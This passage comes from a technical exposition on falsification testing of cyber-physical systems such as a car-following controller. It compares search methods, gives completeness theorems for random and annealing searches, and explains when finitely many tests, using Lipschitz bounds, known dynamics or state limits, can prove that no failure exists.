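| Random tree, local changes | 112 / 3,354 | 133 / 6,537 | 197 / 12,673 |
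| Greedy tree | 78 / 2,509 | 115 / 5,503 | 143 / 10,372 |
| Simplified RRT | 57 / 1,766 | 96 / 4,703 | 110 / 7,518 |
| Full RRT | 72 / 2,397 | 88 / 4,524 | 120 / 8,250 |

On the hard track, simplified RRT needed about a third as much simulation as random scenes and about half as much as Bayesian optimisation. Part of the saving came from testing fewer scenes. The rest came from partial simulation, which reduced the average scene to about 68 control steps, compared with 91 for random scenes. Full RRT chose its tests well, but the extra simulations it ran to compare paths offset the benefit.

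The small differences in the table are less reliable. The number of random tests needed to find a failure has a standard deviation about equal to its average, so an average over 20 attempts is uncertain by roughly a fifth. On the easy track, the genetic algorithm's 96 tests are therefore not clearly worse than the 84 for random scenes. The random trees also did worse than random scenes there, so a more elaborate search does not necessarily help when failures are common.

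The comparison also depended on choices about the rival methods. Bayesian optimisation could not use ordinary coordinates for the obstacles because the winding track is not a rectangle, so Elimelech and colleagues described each position by its distance along the track and its closeness to the right-hand edge. They then ran a standard software package with its default settings, and careful tuning might improve its results. Although meta-planning allows for scenes with different numbers and kinds of objects, every scene in this experiment had three obstacles of the same size. The results are better evidence for the saving from partial simulation than for the method's handling of surroundings that mix discrete and continuous features.

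Elimelech and colleagues present meta-planning as one more technique and do not claim that it will always beat other approaches. The failures in their study were also fairly common. Random scenes took 240 tests on average to produce a collision, so about one scene in 240 causes one. The experiment does not show how these methods would compare if only one scene in a million caused a collision.

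## When a search is certain to find a failure eventually

Even if only one scene in a million caused a collision, uniform random sampling would eventually find one of those scenes. The proof takes a few lines, and the guarantees for more sophisticated searches are based on much the same idea.

### Uniform random sampling

If the falsifying volume $v$ is above zero, the probability that $n$ uniform random tests all miss it is $(1-v)^n$, which falls towards zero as $n$ grows. The probability of never finding a failure is at most $(1-v)^n$ for every $n$, so it must be zero. An endless series of misses is still imaginable, just as a fair coin could come up heads forever.

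A tester who wants a 95% chance of finding a failure needs $(1-v)^n \le 0.05$, which gives

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-v)} \ \approx\ \frac{3}{v}.$$

If $v$ is one in a million in the car-following example, that means about 3 million tests. The times in the table are for simulations run one after another, each taking a minute.

| Falsifying volume | Tests for a 95% chance | Time |
|---|---|---|
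| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | nearly 6 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 5,700 years |

The tester does not know which row applies, so they cannot use the result to decide when to stop. If $v$ is one in a million, the average wait for a failure is a million tests. After a million misses, the average wait is still a million more, because earlier misses do not make a failure on the next test more likely. For any fixed number of tests, a small enough $v$ will probably go undetected. Three million tests will miss a falsifying volume of one in 300 million 99% of the time. Independent tests that all pass can put a statistical upper limit on $v$, but that limit does not depend on what the search would do if it ran forever.

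### Searches that learn from earlier tests

Most of the methods that engineers use do not sample uniformly. Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, proved a convergence theorem for a broad family of random searches that adapt as they go. In round $k$ the search draws a point from a probability distribution $\mu_k$, which may depend on everything it has found so far. It then moves to a point at least as good as both its current point and the one it drew. The theorem requires that, for every region $A$ with positive volume,

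$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\big[1-\mu_k(A)\big]=0.$$

Each factor is the chance that one draw misses $A$, so the condition means the search cannot keep missing $A$ forever. Solis and Wets call the theorem "rather trivial" and remark that many published convergence proofs are complicated versions of it. For falsification, the condition needs to hold only when $A$ is the falsifying set.

The condition allows a search to neglect a region more and more, as long as it does so slowly. Suppose that test $k$ lands in the falsifying set with probability $1/k$, starting from $k=2$. The chance of missing it in every test up to the $n$th is

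$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34\cdots\tfrac{n-1}{n}=\tfrac1n,$$

which tends to zero. If the probability is $1/k^2$ instead, the product tends to one half. Every test still has some chance of finding the failure, yet half of all such searches would never find it, however long they ran.

Solis and Wets also had to exclude failures at isolated points. Their example is a function equal to $x^2$ everywhere except at $x=1$, where it is −10. A search will never find the −10 unless it tests exactly 1. They therefore replaced the minimum with the essential infimum, the largest value that the function stays at or above everywhere except on a set of zero volume. The essential infimum of robustness is negative exactly when the falsifying volume is positive.

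Local searches, which draw only from part of the space near the current point, usually break the condition. Solis and Wets write that for any such method it is not difficult to find a function that traps it. They prove convergence for some local searches when the function has a single bowl-shaped valley and the step size stays above a fixed minimum, but robustness functions often lack this shape. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) observe that local methods need fewer simulations but often get stuck in poor regions when used for falsification.

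### Why the search has to go everywhere

A cleverer search cannot escape the need to sample every region if the tester knows only that robustness is continuous. Suppose a search runs forever on a system that never fails, and leaves some ball in the search space empty. Let the ball have centre $c$ and radius $r$. Now imagine a second system whose robustness is the same except for a dent inside the ball:

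$$\rho'(x)=\rho(x)-h\,\max\!\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{\lVert x-c\rVert}{r}\Big),\qquad h>\rho(c).$$

The new function is continuous and is negative at $c$, so the second system can fail. But it gives the same result as the first system at every point the search tested. With the same results and the same random numbers, the search tests the same points again, none of which is in the ball, and misses the failure.

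A search that is certain to find a failure whenever one exists, for every continuous robustness function, must sample densely, meaning that it eventually tests a point in every ball, however small. Dense sampling is also enough, because a continuous function that is negative at some point is negative throughout a small ball around it, and the search will eventually test a point in that ball.

Assuming that robustness is smooth as well as continuous does not remove the difficulty. Solis and Wets cite Dixon's remark that, even if a function has two continuous derivatives, any number of tests leaves an unsampled region where the function could be changed to put the global minimum there. They conclude that the search for a good stopping rule "seems doomed to fail".

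But a dent in a small ball has to be steep. If robustness is +9 m at the centre and the radius is 0.01, robustness must fall by more than 9 m while the control points change by at most 0.01. An engineer may know that the follower cannot react so sharply. A limit on how fast robustness can change, called a Lipschitz bound, rules out such dents and allows a proof from finitely many tests.

### How slowly annealing must cool

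Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, proved a limit theorem for the random walk behind simulated annealing. They treat the inputs as a very large finite set, since a computer stores each control point with limited precision. The theorem requires that $\beta$ stay fixed, that the proposals can lead from any input to any other in some number of moves, and that two more technical conditions hold. The walk then visits input $x$ with a long-run frequency proportional to $e^{-\beta\rho(x)}$. At $\beta=1$, a walk that continued after finding a failure would visit an input with robustness −0.4 about 30 times as often as one with robustness +3. Every input has a positive frequency, so the walk eventually reaches every counterexample.

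The search can take a very long time to find a failure. How long depends on the mixing time, roughly the number of moves before the starting point stops mattering. Abbas and colleagues describe the mixing time as invariably large, growing as a polynomial in the number of inputs. In the car-following example, a thousand settings for each of six control points would give $10^{18}$ inputs. The theorem also concerns a fixed $\beta$, but Abbas and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during their experiments so that the walk accepted about as many proposals as it rejected.

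Annealing normally raises $\beta$ as the search goes on, which is the same as lowering a temperature $T=1/\beta$. If the temperature falls too quickly, the walk can freeze in a local minimum. Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, found the exact dividing line. For the schedule

$$T(t)=\frac{c}{\ln(1+t)},$$

the probability that the walk is at a global minimum tends to 1 if and only if $c\ge d^*$. Here $d^*$ is the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not a global one. Robini and Reissman (2011) define depth as the smallest climb that gets the walk from that point to a global minimum.

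*Probability and Algorithms* (1992) explains the logarithm in the schedule by adding up the probabilities of escape. Each attempt to leave the deepest local minimum succeeds with probability about $e^{-d^*/T(t)}$, which equals $(1+t)^{-d^*/c}$ for this schedule. If $c\ge d^*$, these probabilities sum to infinity, and infinitely many attempts succeed. If $c$ is smaller, the sum is finite, and the walk may stay in that minimum forever.

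Suppose a car-following search is in a valley where robustness is +3, the only way out is to accept a point at +9, and the search proposes this climb at every step. The valley's depth is 6. With $c=6$, the search accepts the climb with probability $1/(1+t)$ at step $t$, and if it is still in the valley after 1,000 steps, it has a 95% chance of leaving by step 20,000. With $c=3$, the acceptance probability is $1/(1+t)^2$, and a search still in the valley after 1,000 steps has only about one chance in 1,000 of ever leaving. Multiplying the temperature by 0.99 at every step lowers it much faster and breaks the condition for every positive depth. To choose $c$ correctly, a tester would have to know $d^*$, which depends on the shape of the robustness function that the search is meant to explore.

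Other theorems cover continuous inputs. *Convergence theorems for a class of simulated annealing algorithms on ℝ* (Bélisle, 1992) studies continuous functions and requires the probability density of proposals to stay above some positive number everywhere. *Convergence properties of simulated annealing for continuous global optimization* (Locatelli, 1996) introduces cooling schedules that work even when proposals don't cover the whole space. *Simulated Annealing* (Lecchini-Visintini, Lygeros and Maciejowski, 2007) proves guarantees that hold after finitely many steps.

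The classical theorems often do not cover the functions that arise in falsification. Robustness can jump when a tiny change in the input makes a controller switch modes. It can also be a pair of numbers, such as the pair $(k,r)$ that Abbas and colleagues use for systems that switch between modes. Until the system reaches the mode where a violation can occur, $k$ is the number of switches still needed to get there, and $r$ is the distance to the condition that triggers the next switch. They compare pairs by $k$ first, then by $r$, so $(1,8)$ is closer to a violation than $(2,0.5)$.

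The annealing formula requires the difference between two values to be a single number, which pairs don't provide. Abbas and colleagues therefore use one value of $\beta$ when $k$ changes and another when only $r$ changes. In *Convergence proofs for Simulated Annealing falsification of safety properties*, Abbas and Fainekos (2012) pointed out that nobody had proved convergence for discontinuous functions or for functions whose values are vectors, such as these pairs. They derived conditions under which annealing converges to a global minimum in both cases.

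Convergence to a global minimum is more than falsification needs. The theorems describe where the walk settles, but a tester only needs the walk to propose a counterexample once. In the hit-and-run scheme, a proposal can land anywhere in the cube. If the direction is uniformly random and the position along the line is uniform over the allowed range, the probability density of proposing $y$ from $x$ in six dimensions is

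$$\frac{2}{\pi^3\,L\,\lVert y-x\rVert^5},$$

where $L$ is the length of the line inside the cube. Neither $L$ nor the distance can exceed $\sqrt6$, so the density is always at least 0.0003. Each test therefore finds a falsifying set of volume $v$ with probability at least $0.0003v$, whatever the temperature.

A hit-and-run search of this kind is asymptotically complete even if it cools immediately and accepts only improvements. But the guarantee is weak. If failures occupy a millionth of the search space, the bound ensures a 95% chance of finding one only after 10 billion tests, compared with 3 million for uniform sampling. Cooling matters more when the search can propose only short steps, because it must then climb out of each valley to reach other regions. Abbas and colleagues draw the position along the line from a distribution centred on the current point and tune its spread, so their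 search lies between these cases.

### Random trees and the choice of input

Bhatia and Frazzoli describe falsification with rapidly exploring random trees as probabilistically complete, also called asymptotically complete. In their example, a point moves in a plane at limited speed. The tree's nodes are single points with no area, so even a tree that looks dense has not covered any part of the plane.

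People usually expect completeness because random targets keep pulling the tree towards unexplored states, so each extension has some chance of following the next short stretch of a failing run. If a failing run consists of finitely many stretches, and the chance of completing each one never falls below some positive number, the tree completes them all with probability 1.

That chance can be exactly zero in a common version of the method, where every step lasts a fixed time and the search tries several inputs and keeps the one that brings the system closest to the target. In one toy system, the state is a number between 0 and 10 and starts at 0. Input A takes it from 0 to 2, where it stays permanently. Input B takes it from 0 to 3, and from there any input takes it to 4, which violates the specification.

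The search draws its first target uniformly between 0 and 10. If the target is above 2.5, B lands closer, so the search adds state 3 to the tree and soon finds the failure. If the target is below 2.5, A lands closer and the search adds state 2. From then on, any target above 1 is nearest to state 2, which the system cannot leave. Targets below 1 are nearest to state 0, but A always lands closer to them than B. The search keeps simulating the step to state 3 and discarding the result, so it never goes on to state 4. A quarter of all searches draw a first target below 2.5, and these never find the failure, even with unlimited time.

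Choosing the input at random fixes this. In each round, the target falls below 1 with probability 0.1, and the search then picks B with probability 0.5. So the chance that state 3 is still missing after $n$ more rounds is $0.95^n$, which tends to zero. Picking the input that makes the most progress towards the target removes the guarantee in this example, even though it looks like an improvement.

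*Kinodynamic RRTs with Fixed Time Step and Best-Input Extension Are Not Probabilistically Complete* (Kunz and Stilman, 2014) proves that a random tree extended in this way can miss an existing solution however long it runs. *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation* (Kleinbort et al., 2018) proves completeness for a version that chooses both the input and its duration at random. The proof assumes that there is some free space around a solution and that small changes in state or input have only proportionally small effects on the motion. A car that switches abruptly to emergency braking may not meet the second assumption. A claim that random trees are complete therefore needs to specify the rule for extending the tree and the assumptions about the system.

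### Where the conditions fail in practice

The random-sampling proofs first assume that the falsifying volume is positive. If robustness is continuous, any counterexample with negative robustness guarantees this, because nearby signals must fail too. Software can violate the assumption because it often contains exact comparisons. Suppose the follower's program crashes only if the first control point is exactly 0.5. If the control point can be any real number, the falsifying volume is zero. On a computer that stores it to 53 binary digits, about one value in $9\times10^{15}$ causes the crash, and uniform sampling needs about $3\times10^{16}$ tests for a 95% chance of finding it. If the crash needs one exact value for each of the six control points, only one of about $5\times10^{95}$ combinations causes it. Treating the inputs as a finite set makes the theorem apply, but it does not make the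 failure easier to find.

The control points must also be able to express the failure. If the follower fails only when the lead car brakes hard for one second and then accelerates, a search with six five-second control points can run forever, and be complete for the signals it covers, without finding the failure. Using 30 control points of one second each makes the failure expressible, but it can also make counterexamples much rarer. If each control point had to fall within a particular tenth of its range, the falsifying volume would be $10^{-6}$ with six points and $10^{-30}$ with 30. (Many failures are less demanding, because some control points hardly affect them.)

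A tester who does not know how many control points are needed can divide the tests among different numbers. For example, half the tests could use 6 control points, a quarter could use 12, an eighth could use 24, and so on. Each number gets a fixed share of the tests, so an unlimited random search eventually finds any failure that has positive volume at one of these numbers. But only one test in 16 uses 48 control points, and the failure's volume there may be tiny.

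Practical methods give up continued sampling everywhere more readily than any other condition. Consider a cross-entropy search that draws 200 signals per round. It samples the second control point from a normal distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.2. Suppose the standard deviation halves after every round while the mean stays the same, and that a failure requires the second control point to be above 0.95. Each draw has a chance of about 0.0002 of exceeding 0.95 in the first round, about one in a trillion in the second, and even less after that. These chances add up to less than 5% over all draws in all rounds, so at least 95% of such searches never test a value above 0.95. The search narrows because it concentrates on signals similar to those with low robustness values, which also makes it fast when those signals lead to a failure.

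Abbas and colleagues also assume that the simulator is deterministic, so that repeating an input signal always produces the same output. Some simulators violate this assumption because they add sensor noise that the tester does not control, or run several programs whose timing varies. The same signal might then cause a failure in 30% of runs. Uniform sampling can still find a failure eventually, because each test has a positive chance of failing if enough signals have some chance of failing. A search that tries each signal on a fixed grid only once may miss the failure, because the one dangerous signal might pass its only test.

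Fixing the random seed makes runs repeatable by giving each one the same noise, but the search then cannot find failures that occur only with different noise. The tester can instead include the seed among the search inputs, which makes those failures reachable. However, neighbouring seeds usually produce unrelated noise, so lower robustness at one seed gives no reason to try the next.

Some convergence theorems also assume most of what they conclude. Baheri and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, analyse a search that looks for failures in a low-fidelity simulator while adjusting it to match a high-fidelity one. Their theorem is that the process converges to an optimal solution "under suitable conditions on the optimization algorithm". In the proof, they assume that the algorithm reaches a stationary point,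 where small changes no longer reduce robustness to first order. A stationary point can be a local minimum with positive robustness, so the search can reach one and still miss a failure that exists elsewhere.

### Making any search complete

A tester can give any search method asymptotic completeness by spending a fixed fraction of the tests on uniform random sampling. If every tenth test is uniform, the chance of missing the falsifying set in $n$ tests is at most

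$$(1-v)^{\lfloor n/10\rfloor},$$

which tends to zero for every positive $v$. The other nine tests can come from annealing, a neural network or an engineer's guesses. They could even repeat the same harmless signal every time, and the method would still be complete.

Combining random sampling with other searches is an old idea. Devroye (1974), in *On the properties of convergence of statistical search*, proved that pure random search converges with probability 1 and applied his theorems to searches "with a mixture". *Convergence guarantees for generalized adaptive stochastic search methods for continuous global optimization* gives conditions for convergence that also cover algorithms combining random search with deterministic methods.

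Asymptotic completeness is little help in choosing a method, because such a small change is enough to obtain it. For a falsifying volume of one in a million, the mixture guarantees a 95% chance of finding a failure only after 30 million tests, even though a good heuristic might find one in 50 tests. Pedrielli and colleagues note that global search algorithms have guarantees in the limit but often need many evaluations to reach a good solution.

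In Abbas and colleagues' experiments, two methods that both have such guarantees in theory performed very differently, but only when failures were rare. They compared their guided search, which uses annealing, with uniform sampling, giving each 100 runs of up to 1,000 tests. On one requirement for the automatic transmission, uniform sampling found a failure in all 100 runs and annealing in 97. On another, annealing succeeded in 51 runs and uniform sampling in none. They also tested an electronic signal converter while narrowing the range of its input, which made failures harder to find. Annealing succeeded in 84, 58 and then 21 runs, and uniform sampling in 81, 40 and then 1.

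The mixture also limits how many extra tests are needed. If every tenth test is sampled uniformly and the heuristic ignores those results, the combined search needs about 11% more tests than the heuristic alone whenever the heuristic works. When the heuristic searches in the wrong place, the combined search needs at most about ten times as many tests as uniform sampling. These limits are more useful than completeness because they apply to finite searches. They make the mixture a reasonable safeguard against a heuristic that misses failures, provided that failures are common enough for uniform sampling to find them within ten times the usual number of tests.

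The speed of a search also depends on how it uses its random points. Solis and Wets describe a way to make one of their local searches complete by enlarging its step size whenever it becomes too small, but they call the result impractical and expect it to converge very slowly. Another of their methods, which draws points uniformly and runs a local search from each one, is also complete. In their tests on ordinary optimisation problems, it always gave the best results, finding the global minimum with the least work on average.

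## When finitely many tests can prove that no failure exists

Finitely many test runs cannot by themselves prove that a system is safe, because a different system could produce the same results and still fail on an untested signal. A proof also requires some further fact about the system. A limit on how fast robustness can change is enough, and in some cases so are the equations of motion or a limit on the number of internal states.

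### A limit on how fast robustness can change

Annealing has already broken the car-following system, so suppose that engineers redesign the follower's controller. Suppose they also know that if no control point changes by more than $\delta$, the robustness changes by at most $20\delta$ metres. The number 20 is a Lipschitz constant. In general, a function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for any two input signals $x$ and $y$,

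$$|\rho(x)-\rho(y)|\ \le\ L\,\max_i |x_i-y_i|.$$

Each test now gives information about the signals around it. If a signal has a robustness of +3, any other signal is also safe if each of its control points is within 3/20, or 0.15, of the corresponding control point in the tested signal. A set of tests proves the system safe if these safe regions together cover the whole cube.

Dispersion measures how far the tests are from covering the search space. It is the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. Distance is the largest difference in any one control point, so the balls are cubes. If robustness has Lipschitz constant $L$ under this distance, the dispersion is $\delta$, and the lowest robustness among the tests is $\rho_{\min}$, then robustness is at least $\rho_{\min}-L\delta$ everywhere in the space.

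For the redesigned follower, the tester can divide each axis into six equal intervals and test every combination of their midpoints (1/12, 3/12, ..., 11/12). This takes $6^6=46{,}656$ tests, or about 32 days at a minute each. Every point in the cube is then within 1/12 of a tested point on each axis, so its robustness is at most 20/12, or about 1.67 m, below that test's result. If every result exceeds 1.67 m, the cube contains no counterexample.

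If the results are merely non-negative, the tests rule out only failures deeper than 1.67 m, so the gap could still fall to about 3.3 m for some untested signal.

Tests can be spaced unevenly because a higher result clears a larger region. A result of +8 m at the centre of the cube clears every signal whose control points lie between 0.1 and 0.9, which is about a quarter of the volume. A result above 10 m there would clear the entire cube. A tester can therefore start with a few widely spaced tests and add more only where the cleared regions leave gaps. This saves many tests if the system is far from failing in most of the cube.

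For a system with a slim margin everywhere, no choice of tests avoids exponential growth. Suppose the robustness is exactly 5/3 m for every signal, although the tester doesn't know this. Each test clears a cube with sides of 1/6, which is one part in 46,656 of the volume. With fewer than 46,656 tests, some signal $c$ must lie outside every cleared cube, at a distance $r>1/12$ from the nearest test. Now consider a second system with robustness

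$$\rho'(x)=\tfrac53-20\,\max\!\big(0,\ r-\max_i|x_i-c_i|\big).$$

This function also has a Lipschitz constant of 20, and it gives the same result at every test. But at $c$ it equals $\tfrac53-20r$, which is negative. The tests therefore cannot prove the first system safe. The same argument for $d$ control points and a margin of $m$ shows that a proof needs at least

$$N\ \ge\ \left(\frac{L}{2m}\right)^{d}$$

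tests. Halving the margin in the example multiplies the number by 64, to about 3 million. Doubling the number of control points to 12, with the original margin, raises it to 2.2 billion, which would take about 4,100 years at a minute per test.

The proof also depends on $L$ being correct, and the tests cannot establish that. Suppose the grid points are 1/6 apart and neighbouring results never differ by more than 2 m, so the slope between them is at most 12 m per unit. A tester who takes 12 as the Lipschitz constant will accept a set of results whose lowest value is 1.2 m, because the robustness could then fall by at most 1 m between tests. If the true constant is 20, it could fall by 1.67 m and reach −0.47 m.

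The steepest observed slope is only a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, because the steepest part of the function may lie between tests. Doubling the estimate makes an error less likely, but the result is still a guess. A Gaussian process fitted to the same tests gives only a probability, which depends on its own assumptions. If the robustness jumps when the controller switches modes, no Lipschitz constant exists.

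Knowing that robustness is continuous, without knowing a constant, gives a much weaker result. *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* (Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues, 2017) considers searches that divide the input space into cells and keep testing new ones. It shows that if the system and specification are continuous and a counterexample exists with some room around it, there is a cell size below which such a search finds a counterexample after finitely many tests. But the result doesn't give that cell size, so, as with asymptotic completeness, the tester doesn't know when a search that has found nothing has gone on long enough.

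### Why good coverage is not a proof

Without a Lipschitz constant, dispersion only measures coverage. It doesn't depend on the test results, so a safe system and a system that fails between the tests get the same score.

Star discrepancy is another such measure. For each box in the search space, it compares the share of the tests inside the box with the box's share of the volume, and it reports the largest difference. For a set $P$ of $k$ tests in a space $B$,

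$$D^*(P)=\sup_J\left|\frac{\#(P\cap J)}{k}-\frac{\mathrm{vol}(J)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}\right|,$$

where $J$ ranges over the boxes. (The standard definition uses only boxes that share one fixed corner of the space.) A low value means that the tests are evenly spread. Dang, in *Semi-formal Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a box that holds two of seven tests and a quarter of the volume, a difference of about 0.04. She also compares three sets of 100 points. The Faure and Halton sequences, which mathematicians designed to spread points evenly, have star discrepancies of 0.048 and 0.05. A set from an ordinary random-number generator has 0.1. Even a value of 0.048 allows a box with nearly 5% of the volume to contain no tests, and every signal in that box could be a counterexample.

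Measures based on averages can make a gap even harder to see. Corso and colleagues describe one that uses the distance from each point on a grid over the space to the nearest test, capped at the grid spacing. The coverage is 1 minus the average of these distances, measured in grid spacings. If a tester runs all but one of the 46,656 tests in the car-following example, this coverage is 99.998%, even though the missing test might be the one that fails.

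Adimoolam and colleagues use a measure called cell occupancy, which is the logarithm of the number of cells that contain a test, divided by the logarithm of the total number of cells. They chose logarithms to keep the values in a convenient range when there are many cells. With 46,656 cells, a thousand tests, each in a different cell, give an occupancy of 64%, although 98% of the cells are empty.

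These measures are more useful for guiding a search. Adimoolam and colleagues combine coverage and robustness to decide which regions to sample, then start CMA-ES from the most promising points. Dang reports that this method found a failure in all four attempts on a simulated engine-control system. CMA-ES alone found none in four attempts of 5,000 seconds each. The advantage was less clear on an industrial fuel-control model. The method succeeded in three of four attempts with one division of the space into cells and in one of four with another, while uniform random sampling succeeded in three.

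Corso and colleagues write that testing can end when coverage gets close to 1. This is a reasonable way to decide when to stop testing, but it does not rule out a failure. Adimoolam and colleagues more cautiously say that when a search finds no bugs, coverage can only add confidence.

### When the tester knows the equations

A tester who knows the equations of motion can calculate a valid Lipschitz constant instead of estimating one. Cheng and Kumar (2008), in *Sampling-based Falsification and Verification of Controllers for Continuous Dynamic Systems*, do this for runs of a fixed length. They consider systems of the form $\dot x=f(x,u)$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ is the input, and assume known constants $L_x$ and $L_u$ such that

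$$\lVert f(x,u)-f(x',u')\rVert\ \le\ L_x\lVert x-x'\rVert+L_u\lVert u-u'\rVert.$$

This limits how quickly two runs with similar starting states and inputs can drift apart. The search samples starting states with dispersion $\alpha_x$ and inputs with dispersion $\alpha_u$, and builds runs step by step from the samples. To save work, it can also merge states that are close together. A proof requires the samples to satisfy

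$$\lambda\alpha_x+\gamma\alpha_u<\frac{\varepsilon}{L_b},$$

where $L_b$ is the Lipschitz constant of the safety score as a function of the run. The multipliers $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ account for the drift and grow exponentially with the length of the run. The search treats any score below $\varepsilon$ as a failure. If it finds none, every sampled run clears the margin $\varepsilon$, and no run of the system can have a negative score. This is the same reasoning as requiring every car-following test to exceed 1.67 m.

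In one of Cheng and Kumar's examples, an object moves across a plane under a constant sideways force of unknown size between 5 and 15, and must stay out of a square region. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the condition allows the sampled forces to be 0.28 apart, so fewer than 40 simulations were enough to prove the system safe for every force in the range.

Another example shows how pessimistic the condition can be. A quantity $y$ starts between 0 and 0.1, changes according to $\dot y=0.2\,y\sin t^2$, and must not be between 0.5 and 1.5 after nine seconds. Cheng and Kumar first calculated a $\lambda$ of about $10^{32}$, which would require more starting values than anyone could test. Rescaling the variables reduced it to 1,340. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the search still returned a false alarm, because the margin was so wide that any positive final value counted as a failure. They then reduced $\varepsilon$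 to 0.05 and the dispersion to 0.000025, which corresponds to about 2,000 starting values, and proved the system safe.

This equation can be solved exactly, and the solution shows that a difference between two starting values never grows by more than about 20%, so a single simulation from 0.05 would have been enough. Cheng and Kumar's condition required 2,000 simulations because it is based on the worst case, in which runs drift apart at the fastest rate the constants allow, at every moment and in every direction. Cheng and Kumar call their conditions conservative and say that most practical problems would need very dense sampling.

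Bhatia and Frazzoli avoid the growth with run length, and their proofs cover runs of any length. The price is a restriction to linear systems that move in discrete steps,

$$x(i+1)=A\,x(i)+B\,u(i),$$

with known matrices $A$ and $B$. The system must be stable, so its state stays in a bounded region, and the inputs must be able to push the state in every direction. A system may also switch between several linear modes of this kind.

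For resolution completeness, an empty search at level $j$ must end in finite time with a proof that

$$\mathcal R^\circ(\mathcal U_j)\cap\mathcal T=\emptyset.$$

Here $\mathcal U_j$ is the family of input signals at that level, which never exceed $l_j$, a number below the largest allowed input of 1. $\mathcal R^\circ(\mathcal U_j)$ is the interior of the set of states these signals can reach, and $\mathcal T$ is the set of unsafe states.

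The unused part of the input range, $1-l_j$, makes the proof possible. The algorithm divides the state space into cells of size $\varepsilon_j$ and requires

$$\varepsilon_j\ \le\ \frac{1-l_j}{\lVert\Gamma^+\rVert},\qquad \Gamma=[\,B\ \ AB\ \cdots\ A^{k-1}B\,].$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ converts $k$ successive inputs into the change they cause in the state. Its pseudo-inverse $\Gamma^+$ converts a desired change into inputs that produce it. If inputs up to $l_j$ can bring the system to one point in a cell, the unused part of the input range is enough to move the end of the run to any other point in that cell. Finding one such point therefore shows that the whole cell is reachable. Because the state stays in a bounded region, there are finitely many cells, and the search ends when it can't reach any new ones.

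Suppose a system's state is a single number that starts at 0 and follows $x(i+1)=0.5x(i)+u(i)$. The system is unsafe if $x$ reaches 1.9. For one step, $\lVert\Gamma^+\rVert=1$, so cells of width 0.2 allow inputs up to 0.8. If an input of 0.75 takes the state from 0 to 0.75, then inputs between 0.6 and 0.8 take it to every point in the cell from 0.6 to 0.8.

Inputs up to 0.8 cannot push the state past 1.6, so the search ends by proving them safe. But an input held at 1 pushes the state towards 2, so the system can fail. With cells of width 0.025, the input limit rises to 0.975. Inputs of that size can push the state almost to 1.95, and the search is then certain to find the failure.

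The uncovered part of the input range can be large. In Bhatia and Frazzoli's example with two state variables and two modes, a search that found no failure guaranteed that none existed for inputs up to 79% of the maximum. In an example with five state variables, the limit was 57%. Raising that limit to 90% would require cells about 4.3 times smaller along each of the five axes, or about 1,500 times as many cells.

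Both methods need more than black-box access to the system. Cheng and Kumar's search needs Lipschitz constants for the equations of motion, and it needs access to the simulator's state to merge nearby states. Bhatia and Frazzoli's algorithms use the matrices to calculate whether the system can get from one cell to another, instead of simulating randomly chosen inputs. Bhatia and Frazzoli note that similar algorithms would work for nonlinear systems if someone could find a cell size with the same property.

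### A limit on the number of internal states

Some systems behave like a machine with finitely many internal states, in which each input produces an output and determines the next state. In *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) showed how to prove that such a machine meets a specification. Their method, black-box checking, is the basis of Waga's cycle of learning a model, checking it and comparing it with the system. The tester must know the possible inputs and a number $n$ that is at least as large as the number of states. The machine must be deterministic, and the tester must be able to reset it to its starting state. If the learned model violates the specification, the tester runs the inputs that cause the violation on the real machine. Either the machine also violates the specification, or the model is wrong and the learning algorithm uses the result to build a larger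 one. If the model meets the specification, the tester runs a conformance test, which is a set of input sequences that would expose any difference between the model and a machine with at most $n$ states. If a difference appears, the learning algorithm corrects the model and the cycle starts again. Otherwise the model and the machine behave identically, so the machine meets the specification.

In a simplified version of the car-following example, each input makes the lead car either accelerate or brake hard for five seconds. The output is whether the gap stayed above 5 m. Suppose the gap becomes too small only when the lead car brakes three times in a row. The machine then has three states, which record whether the last zero, one or two inputs were braking.

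After trying each input once, the learning algorithm produces a model with one state, in which the gap is always large enough. If the tester believes that the machine has at most two states, the conformance test needs only the four sequences of two inputs. All four pass, so the tester wrongly concludes that the system is safe. If the limit were three states, the test would include all eight sequences of three inputs, and braking three times in a row would reveal the failure.

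The steps of the proof are valid in both cases, but in the first case the proof starts from a false assumption. The four sequences show only that the system either meets the specification or has more than two states. Peled and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a tester who knows no upper limit on the number of states and runs the method until time runs out. If no error has appeared, either the machine is correct or its size and the length of its shortest counterexample both exceed a bound that depends on how long the tester searched.

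A tester could choose a very high limit $n$ on the number of states to be safe, but this makes the conformance test much longer. If there are $p$ possible inputs and the model has $l$ states, the test's length grows in proportion to $p^{\,n-l+1}$. With ten possible inputs, each state added to the limit makes the test about ten times as long.

Peled and colleagues use machines that work like combination locks to prove that some exponential growth in testing time is unavoidable. With ten inputs and seven states, a machine might fail only after six particular inputs in a row. A tester who applies fewer than a million inputs must leave at least one sequence of six untried, and that sequence could be the combination. Peled and colleagues point out that such machines are unusual, and that for almost all randomly generated machines the method finds an existing error quickly. Proving that there is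 no error still takes time exponential in $n-l$.

The method also fits cars poorly, because speeds and gaps vary continuously. If a simulator stores the gap and the two speeds as 64-bit numbers, there are up to $2^{192}$, or about $6\times10^{57}$, combinations. This is a valid upper bound for those three quantities, but it is far too large to use in a conformance test. Waga makes the method usable for such systems by reducing the input signals to a short list of values and the outputs to true-or-false statements. Any proof then covers only input signals built from the listed values.

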